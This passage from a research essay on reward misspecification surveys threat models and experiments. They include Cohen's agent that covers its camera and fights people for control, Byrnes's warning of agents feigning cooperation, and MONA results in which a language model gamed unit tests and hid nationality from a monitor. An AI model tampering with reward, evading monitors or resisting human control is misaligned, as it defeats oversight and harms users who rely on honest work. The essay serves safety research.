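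These results weaken Byrnes's first premise, because they show that an agent can be very capable and still have no incentive to tamper. They don't make the fitness assistant safe, however, because it can force exercise without tampering with the reward function or the step count.

### The box, the camera and six assumptions

"Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (*AI Magazine*, 2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, presents a thought experiment that Cohen also explains in the Hear This Idea episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the number, software reads it, and the agent receives it as a reward. The box removes the problem of measuring the true objective, so any remaining problem must come from how the reward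 reaches the agent.

The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit everything that has happened so far, but the agent can tell them apart by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Suppose, for illustration, that the box reads 0.6 and the agent expects it to stay there. If the reward depends on the box, the agent loses at most 0.6 by spending one step on the test. If the reward depends on the camera, the agent gains 0.4 on that step and every later one, which adds up to $0.4 \times 100 = 40$ at a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability above about 1.5 percent. At $\gamma = 0$, where only the next reward counts, the probability would have to exceed 60 percent.

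In the experiment, the card works, and the agent then wants to keep it in place forever and stop anyone from removing it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a similar agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera. Cohen argues there that such an agent could always use more energy to make its sensors more secure, and would end up competing with people for the energy they need to grow food.

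The paper makes six assumptions, which in plain language are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the idea that its reward depends on the physical signal.
4. It can test that idea cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
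6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen has identified ways to avoid several of these. Very cautious agents, or agents that stay close to human behaviour, can break the second. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might break the third, because it has no reason to imagine that a computer runs the game. Agents with short horizons can break the fourth, as the calculation at $\gamma = 0$ suggests, and physically isolating an agent together with its operator can break the fifth. He doubts that many developers would take such precautions unless the law required it.

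The university describes the work as an analysis of AI "that does not yet exist". The first and last assumptions depend most on such AI, since the first requires an agent that reasons at least as well as people about an unfamiliar world and the last requires one that wins when people try to stop it.

### Does an agent want its reward?

Critics have concentrated on the first assumption. Many draw on Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who argued in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. During training, the learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. This shapes the policy, but the agent need not want reward or even know what it is. A robot that earned points for cans might end up wanting cans, tidy desks or something stranger that was correlated with both, and it might have no interest in editing its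 points.

One critic of Cohen's paper imagined a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. The monk is good at thinking of hypotheses, as the first assumption requires, yet he doesn't pursue the reward he has discovered.

Cohen replies that an agent can't be excellent at earning reward in general without trying to earn it. Suppose someone keeps giving an agent unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, the agent must find out what raises the score and then do that. An agent that has learned this strategy should find it useful elsewhere. He adds that humans are poor evidence about pure reinforcement learners, because evolution gave people instincts they did not learn from reward.

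The video game example makes it plausible that a flexible agent would learn to seek a high score, but wanting a high score doesn't imply wanting to seize the machine that records it. Turner's argument is strongest for agents that have only learned habits that worked, and weaker for agents that plan by predicting their future reward, which is the kind Cohen and his colleagues analyse. Silver and Sutton also want agents that plan, although those agents could judge their plans by a learned value function that differs from the reward.

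Even an agent that doesn't want reward may interfere with it. Quintin Pope, who has worked with Turner, observed that an AI would probably want control of its reward button to stop training from changing its values. Byrnes thinks it makes little difference whether an agent is ruthless because it thinks about reward or because ruthlessness has come to seem right to it. Turner's argument gives more reason for hope, though, because an agent whose aims differ from its reward could have acquired good aims.

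### Goal misgeneralisation and the addictive drug

A perfect reward function would not be enough to make an agent safe if the agent's aims can differ from its reward. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns an aim that fits the reward in training but departs from the intended aim in new situations. Byrnes treats this as a separate failure from reward misspecification because an agent that plans ahead uses its value function to judge a plan before it receives any reward for carrying it out. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the approximation can fail for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried.

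His example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person expects addiction to be bad, and this learned value keeps them from ever taking it. Some people also change how their bodies respond to a drug, as when someone with an opioid addiction takes naltrexone. Most people would call this sensible, but an agent that overrides or edits its reward function is very hard to predict for the programmer who wrote it.

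An agent that keeps learning corrects many such errors. It tries something, gets less reward than it expected, and revises its estimate. Byrnes allows for this but sees two exceptions. Some plans, such as escaping to another computer, can't be undone once the agent learns they were a mistake. The agent may also avoid the experience that would correct it, just as a person who never takes a drug never feels its reward.

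This creates a dilemma for designers, which Byrnes describes in *Reward Function Design*, a December 2025 guide to his ideas. If training fits the agent's desires too closely to the reward, the agent exploits every error in the reward. If training stops early, its desires depend on chance events in its history and on how it extends its concepts to new cases. Byrnes sees no reason to expect the two failures to cancel out, though in principle they could.

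### Would useful agents require a solution anyway?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay offered a more optimistic argument. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed how easily reinforcement learning could produce reward hacking. If that continued, the commenter suggested, AI systems doing research might write papers that look good but are wrong, and programs that pass tests but don't work. Progress would stall until developers solved reward hacking, and the solution would also help with safety.

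Byrnes thinks developers could make very useful agents without finding a reward function that is safe to maximise. They could give an agent \$100,000 and promise to press a reward button if it turned this into \$1 billion. After withdrawing the money, they would spend a year looking for crimes or other foul play before pressing the button. Developers could reward results they would not have known how to achieve, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Byrnes expects this to work until the agent can seize the button.

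The commenter objected that human checks are slow and expensive, and remove much of the benefit of automation. But a single check on a billion-dollar business would cost little compared with the profit. The plan also needs an agent that can learn from a reward that arrives years after most of the work. Byrnes concedes that such algorithms don't exist yet, but he expects them to arrive before general AI.

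His reply therefore works best where results eventually become obvious. He excludes alignment research, because people have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct, and an AI could earn the reward by being persuasive. Companies could then have very profitable agents while the safety problem remained unsolved. The commenter is more hopeful because they think checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it.

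### A field of reward function design

Byrnes wants researchers to study the choice of reward as a subject in its own right. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, also from December 2025, he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can produce a completely different agent. For example, a program that gets 1 for losing a board game and −1 for winning learns to lose extremely well.

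Byrnes illustrates the central difficulty with a reward that punishes lying. It can punish a lie only when someone or something detects it, so in practice it punishes getting caught. An agent that sometimes lies successfully earns more reward for it and gradually learns that undetected lying is good. Byrnes calls such rewards behaviourist because they depend only on the agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. *Reward Function Design* argues that they will eventually produce agents that pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do otherwise. Almost all reward functions in the research literature are behaviourist. One exception is a reward for curiosity, which depends on whether the agent finds something new.

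The alternative is a reward that also depends on the agent's thoughts. Byrnes believes that human social instincts work like this. A person who realises that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels good at once, although nothing outside their head has changed. A fear of spiders shows why this is useful. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, a frightened person could avoid the punishment by closing their eyes, much as Cohen's agent covers its camera. Closing their eyes doesn't help because the brain also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby.

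Building such a reward would require interpretability, meaning methods for reading what a neural network represents. Designers would have to recognise a thought such as "this person is suffering" even as the agent learned new concepts. Byrnes has hypotheses about how the brain does this, but he says they need much more experimental evidence.

The agent might also learn to think in ways that the reward doesn't recognise. Byrnes acknowledges this danger and compares it to compassion fatigue, in which people shut others out because feeling for them has become too hard. He thinks human brains limit the problem well enough that it is worth studying how. But human social instincts produce kindness only some of the time, so researchers who copied them would still have to work out which parts to change.

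## The case for keeping human judgement inside the reward

Byrnes wants researchers to find a better reward function. A third group of researchers expects people to keep writing faulty ones and wants agents to allow for that. They think a written reward describes only part of what people want, so an agent should stay uncertain about the rest and people should keep supplying judgement as it learns.

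### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot comes across some, her reward gives it no good reason to avoid it.

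Alice tested only maps without lava, where a reward that punished lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it. We therefore can't tell from her choice of the second what she would want near lava. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the designer's reward as a good choice for the training environments only, and works out what else the designer might have meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

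Their model gives each route $\xi$ a reward of $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. In this example, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the cells of each terrain that the route crosses, and the weights $w$ give the reward per cell. Alice writes the weights $\tilde w$, but her true objective has weights $w^*$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average counts for the routes that the robot takes on the training map $\tilde M$ when it follows her written reward. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good results on that map, judged by her true objective:

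$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

The number $\beta$ describes how good she is at choosing rewards. At $\beta = 0$ she picks one at random. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, so that the agent can calculate how probable each candidate $w$ is, given what Alice wrote:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

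$P(w)$ is the probability that the agent gave $w$ beforehand. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable just because all of those rewards score well under it. This sum usually takes too much computation, because each term requires the agent to solve a planning problem. As a shortcut, the agent can work out how it would have behaved in training under the written reward and treat that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

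### The lava example in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training map has two routes to the target, one over four cells of dirt and the other over four cells of grass. Alice's reward is −1 for each cell of dirt and −2 for each cell of grass, and her program scores lava as if it were dirt. The robot considers four candidates for what she really wants, which are also the only four rewards she could have written, and initially gives them equal probability. We set $\beta = 1$ and assume that the robot always follows the best route under the reward it has.

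If Alice's true objective treats lava like dirt, the dirt route is worth −4 to her and the grass route −8. Three of the four rewards that she could have written send the robot over the dirt, and the other sends it over the grass. The probability that she would write the reward she did is therefore

$$\frac{e^{-4}}{3e^{-4}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.331.$$

The probability is the same whether she thinks that lava destroys the robot or that lava is valuable, because the training map has no lava. If she prefers grass to dirt, the dirt route is worth −8 to her and the grass route −4, and the probability falls to $e^{-8}/(3e^{-8}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.017$. The table lists the rounded probabilities and what each candidate implies on a new map, where the robot can either cross two cells of dirt and one of lava or detour over five cells of dirt.

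| What Alice might want | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability | Crossing the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is like dirt (the written reward) | −1 | −2 | −1 | 33% | −3 | −5 |
| Lava destroys the robot | −1 | −2 | −20 | 33% | −22 | −5 |
| Lava is valuable | −1 | −2 | 18 | 33% | 16 | −5 |
| Grass is better than dirt | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2% | −5 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava, because crossing scores −3 and avoiding it scores −5. A robot that averages over the candidate rewards also crosses. The candidates that treat lava as deadly cancel out those that treat it as valuable, leaving an average of −1 per cell, the same as in Alice's original program. Uncertainty therefore protects the robot only if it is also cautious.

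Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample candidate rewards from these probabilities and make the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score. The worst score is −22 for crossing the lava and −10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour, even though Alice never mentioned lava. Because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another, the robot also has to measure each route against a reference point, such as staying where it is.

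The tests of the method used simulated maps and no human designers. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava covered 5 percent of the test map. The cautious robot ran into lava less often than one that followed the reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but later one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, much as points stopped matching progress in the boat race. The cautious robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

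In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing how each cell looked. The robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. Every method did much worse when a classifier first had to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

### Feedback that continues through training

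Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed that people should keep giving feedback while the agent trains, rather than state their wishes only once. The agent and the reward model train side by side, using reinforcement learning from human preferences. Whenever the agent's behaviour changes, the user judges the new results and the reward model learns from those judgements.

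Continuing feedback matters because agents learn to exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score kept rising while the agent's actual game score plummeted. With continuing feedback, the user can mark the new behaviour down and the model can learn from the correction.

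The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and machine learning has succeeded with other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what a cat looks like. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Solving this puzzle can take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly.

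Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question, for example, is as hard as answering it. Leike and colleagues reply that judging becomes easier if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. But a persuasive explanation can be wrong, which is why Byrnes excluded alignment research from the uses of his reward button.

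For tasks that people can't judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose training assistant agents first. A user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel could not read every draft. Other agents, trained in the same way on easier tasks, could summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development. The user would judge the novel with their help. Agents trained to write novels this way could then help people judge harder tasks. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one stage to the next. They say that their research direction might not succeed, and that exploitation of the reward model may be its greatest weakness.

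In this scheme the user judges the results of the agent's actions, so it is closer to Silver and Sutton's user feedback than to the prejudgement they criticise. In the next method, people judge actions in advance for safety.

### MONA, or approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) share Byrnes's expectation that finding and patching faults will stop working as agents become more capable. They worry about strategies that nobody understands, in which several harmless-looking steps combine to earn an undeserved reward. In their method, MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), the agent looks only one step ahead, while an overseer scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be in the long run.

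An ordinary agent maximises its expected return. In state $s$, a MONA agent instead chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer can see the point of.

In Camera Dropbox, one of the test environments, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. Its designers want it to push in only one box. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The intended solution earns $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ and the trick earns $2 - 0.15 = 1.85$, so an ordinary agent learns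 the trick.

If the overseer scores each move by the reward the agent would still get if it finished the task honestly, a move towards the hole leaves 4 steps and scores 0.96, while a move towards the camera leaves 6 and scores 0.94. The MONA agent moves towards the hole, because the extra point from the second box comes later and does not count. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described tampering as an investment that an agent makes now for high reward later. Under MONA, tampering benefits the agent only if the overseer also thinks it worthwhile.

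Farquhar and colleagues used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model in their other two environments, and gave the ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on tests that neither agent had written.

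In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the constructed dataset, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA agent averaged about that much. The ordinary agent exceeded it by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant.

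A second model monitored the summaries for mentions of nationality and almost never found any. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead of penalising them, but the ordinary agent still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The monitor therefore probably did not cause the concealment, but it did not reveal it either.

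*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, reports the original team's published results for agents with neural network policies. The ordinary agent used the camera trick 91.5 percent of the time, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer, which knew the right solution, with one that had to learn from examples. The best agent trained this way also never used the trick, but it did what its designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million, so the low figure may only reflect too little training. It is too early to say whether a longer run would bring the trick back.

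### Why the overseer must not look at the results

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's scores in the loan task by letting the plan run and seeing how it turned out. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

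They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand, not on what it achieves. Silver and Sutton advise the opposite.

Even with a careful overseer, MONA removes only the incentive to prepare a trick over several steps. An agent can still earn approval with a single bad action, such as flattering the user or writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than people can judge accurately, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

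### When the user is wrong about the agent

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice knew how her robot would behave on the training map. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider users who misunderstand what the agent can do or how its surroundings work. In their simplest example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the user confuses the two. The user rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state.

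This reward would work perfectly in the world the user imagines, but a reward that worked in the real world would look wrong to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that there may be no single reward function that produces the desired outcome in both worlds, so an agent can't always solve the problem by searching for the user's "true" reward. Their example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. If the user could reward arriving in the safe state instead, the confusion would do no harm. But false beliefs can also lead people to leave things out. For example, someone who thinks a robot can't jump onto the table won't think to forbid it.

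The user's expectations about which states the agent should reach and which it should avoid carry over from the imagined world to the real one. The proposed method starts from a description of what the user believes. The agent works out which states it would always visit in that imagined world, and which it would never visit, if it followed the written reward as well as possible. The first are possible goals and the second may be forbidden. The agent then looks for a plan in the real world that fits both lists. If there is none, it asks the user about the states that prevent one.

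In five kinds of small grid world, with maps of up to 144 cells, the method needed an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, depending on the map. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, broke an average of 0.9 to 6 of the user's expectations. The comparison is weak evidence about the original inverse reward design, because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out its probability calculations to save time. They also gave their own method an accurate description of the user's beliefs and correct answers to every question. The results show that a few good questions can replace a lot of guessing, at least when the agent already knows how the user is mistaken.

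### When the right reward is not among the candidates

An agent that is uncertain between several rewards can still be wrong about all of them. If the row for deadly lava is missing from the table above, the worst case is −5 for crossing and −10 for the detour, so a cautious robot would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot recorded only the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants.

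Considering more candidate rewards helps with lava, and so does using a neural network that can represent far more kinds of reward, as Leike and colleagues do. But Byrnes's objection to retuning applies here too. Uncertainty between candidates doesn't protect anyone if all of them reward coercion. Adding candidates also makes a cautious agent less likely to try anything new, because there are more ways the result might be terrible.

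### What caution costs

The robot in the example takes the detour even if the lava is valuable, giving up a route worth 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid if it had never seen one. An agent in an open-ended environment meets unfamiliar things all the time, and one that avoided them all would be of little use.

The expected solution was to ask the designer. One question about lava would settle three of the four rows in the table. *Expectation Alignment* shows that an agent can find such questions on small maps by limiting them to states that affect its plan. A household assistant would have far more to ask about, and it would need to recognise an important question before acting. How much of this work people can do, and how reliably, is a separate problem.

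### Does human approval limit performance?

Silver and Sutton object that human judgement limits how well an agent can perform. Leike and colleagues can reply that their users judge outcomes, so an agent may reach a good result by a method that nobody would have recommended. The objection applies more strongly to MONA, because its overseer has to see in advance why each step is worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can do better than an expert. Suppose a chess player could state exactly how likely they were to win from any position. An agent that checked every legal move and chose the one that left the player with the best chance would win at least as often as the player, and more often if the player sometimes overlooked good moves. The agent improves on the expert's choices by using the expert's own judgement of positions. The proof requires that judgement to be exact,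 but real overseers have to estimate.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value surprised the experts, "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve. They argue in defence that Go's reward is exact. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or could exploit an error in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. In the programming experiment, the agent with the higher measured reward wrote the worse code.

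The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, because they can do only limited harm and monitoring usually catches it. The method is meant for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. How much performance it sacrifices also depends on the task. A developer training an agent to prove theorems with an exact checker would lose good proofs by requiring a mathematician to approve each step. For an agent that runs a business, the same rule would exclude some excellent ideas, but also frauds that nobody would have detected.

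## Whether learning from interaction makes a wrong reward worse

The three views differ on how to handle a wrong reward, but all of them predict that an agent that gathers its own data will find the reward's faults. A system trained on a fixed dataset might never come across the behaviour that exploits those faults. The size of this difference depends on how many behaviours the system compares and how far training lets it move away from behaviour that people have already seen.

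### A fault that one behaviour in 10,000 triggers

Suppose a program scores an agent's work, and one behaviour in 10,000 triggers a fault that doubles the score. If people record 100 behaviours as training data, the chance that the fault turns up at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.01.$$

Suppose each behaviour an agent tries has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an error in the reward. An agent that tries a million behaviours will trigger the error about 100 times on average. The chance that it never does is $0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero.

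An imitator copies a behaviour about as often as it occurs in the data. If the fault appears once in a log of 100 behaviours, the imitator repeats it roughly once in 100 attempts. A log of a million behaviours would contain the fault many times, but the imitator would copy it only once in 10,000 attempts.

An agent that learns from reward triggers a fault in that reward more often as it trains. Suppose ordinary behaviours earn 1, the behaviour that triggers the fault earns 2, and each round of training multiplies every behaviour's probability by $e^{\text{reward}}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of the faulty behaviour start at 1 to 9,999 and grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round. The agent triggers the fault 1.5 percent of the time after five rounds, 69 percent after ten, and 99.7 percent after fifteen.

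Real training is less regular. An agent that tries 1,000 behaviours per round has about a 10 percent chance of triggering the fault in the first round, so training may look healthy for a while before the fault has any effect. Agents also don't try behaviours at random, since smaller rewards along the way can lead them towards a fault, as the targets in the boat race did, or away from it.

### Choosing the best of many imperfect scores

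Most rewards don't have one dramatic fault. They are slightly wrong about everything. Let each option have a true value $V$ and a score $S = V + E$, where $E$ is an error that has nothing to do with $V$. Suppose that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this situation. When the averages are zero, it becomes

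$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of any score is true value and half is luck. The table gives averages for an agent that tries a number of options and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Options tried | Top score | True value of that option | Best true value on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
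| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the number of options the agent searches grows from ten to a million, the amount by which the score overstates the true value of its choice grows from 1.1 to 3.4. But the true value rises too, and with errors of this kind, more searching never makes the outcome worse.

### Errors with heavy tails

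Under the normal distribution, an error more than 10 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in $10^{23}$ options. Many faults in real rewards produce large errors far more often. For example, a boat that has found a lagoon full of targets can keep scoring until the game ends.

Suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z^2$. Then one option in 100 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If true values still follow the bell curve, an option that scores 3 has an average true value of about 1, but the average falls to 0.3 for an option that scores 10 and 0.003 for one that scores 1,000. The best-scoring option out of a million typically scores around 1,000, and nearly all of that is error. On average, it is about as good as an option picked at random and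 worse than the best-scoring option from a short search.

Even in this case, the agent does no worse than it would by choosing at random. It does worse only if the error in the reward is related to the true value, so that the behaviour that earns the most reward also damages the true objective. For example, the boat had to give up the race to circle.

### Four simulations from 2022

Pan and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in agents trained in four simulated environments with nine misspecified rewards. The agents controlled some of the cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent trained on a proxy reward, and the researchers then measured how well it did on the true reward.

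The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they also earned less true reward. For four of those five, true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, at which point the agent had switched to a different strategy. For example, agents with larger networks held cars at the on-ramp, whereas those with smaller networks let them merge.

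The other failures are less clear-cut. In the epidemic, larger networks tightened the rules before hospitals began to fill, which kept both illness and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the proxy left out the political cost of restricting people who could see no sign of danger. Many public health officials would call it good policy. In the insulin task, the proxy measured only the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices, \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units, and the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

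Pan and colleagues also made their agents more capable in other ways. In Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly, true reward rose and then fell as training went on. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing for infections had a similar but slight effect.

Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew, and most of these only gave the wrong weight to something the designers had already included. One of the four rewarded the Riverraid pilot for staying alive and shooting little, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards went up. Another of the four, the reward for jerky movement, did lower the true reward when training ran longer, so a proxy that is harmless as networks grow may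 still do harm when something else changes.

In most of the environments, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference between the two. A designer who checked only this correlation would have seen little cause for concern.

The experiments show what happens when an agent can search better. They don't compare learning by interaction with learning from a fixed dataset, because all these agents learned by interaction.

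### Language models in the boat race

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested agents built from language models on their own text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small puzzles that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In five of the puzzles, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. The models received the grid as typed characters, along with the symbol that represented them and the moves available, but not the aim.

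One puzzle is a simplified boat race in which the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles around a circuit in the right direction. It can also collect the reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth over a single tile. In another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a square where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the points either way.

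Çağatan and Zhao trained four open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The table gives rounded results for the two largest.

| Puzzle | Parameters | Observed reward, before and after | Hidden score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 7 billion | −24, then 22 | −23, then 0 |
| Boat race | 14 billion | −35, then 22 | −29, then 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50, then 25 | −56, then 10 |
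| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63, then 40 | −63, then 25 |

The Absent Supervisor figures for the 7-billion-parameter model come from two of three runs, because the third stalled. The runs with the 14-billion-parameter model stopped early for lack of computing budget.

Training opened a gap of 15 to 22 points between the observed reward and the hidden score, and the models learned the back-and-forth trick. But the hidden score also improved, since the untrained models had been close to the worst possible result. In these two puzzles, the larger models still learned something useful from the wrong reward, though less than one would infer from the observed reward. This result is closer to the bell-curve calculation than to Pan and colleagues' traffic jam.

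In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that received no training on the puzzle, raced round the track and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The trained models earned an observed reward of 22 with the trick, so racing properly would have earned them at least as much, but they never tried it. Pan and colleagues' larger agents failed because they searched further and found a strategy with a higher reward, whereas the language models stopped searching at the first strategy that earned any. Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, since a model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward and training then reinforces what it did.

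A longer memory of past moves, credit for individual steps, a bonus for randomness and prompts that encouraged exploration were all meant to make the models explore, but none led them to the intended strategy. Stating the aim in the prompt worked better. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22 without any training when its prompt included an instruction to complete laps, although it still did much worse than the Thinking model did without that instruction.

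### Wrong rewards on a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a log of situations, actions and rewards that others have collected, and it doesn't act until training is over. Unlike an imitator, it tries to improve on the logged behaviour by favouring actions that led to high returns, so a wrong reward ought to mislead it badly.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning from logged interaction often doesn't make the effects of a wrong reward worse. They took standard logs and replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. In one task, the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward as fast as possible without falling over. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policies that had produced the logs, and sometimes better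 than agents trained on the right rewards. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms and dozens of datasets.

The proposed explanation is pessimism. An offline agent can't test an action that is missing from the log, so most offline algorithms assume the worst about it. As an invented example, suppose that a robot truly earns 0.5 per step for hopping forward, but someone has reversed the sign. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless run of hops is then worth $-0.5 \times 100 = -50$. The recordings stop when the robot falls, so the agent has no data on what comes afterwards and values it at −1 per step, or −100 in total. The agent therefore keeps hopping, and it hops forward because nearly every long recording shows a robot doing so.

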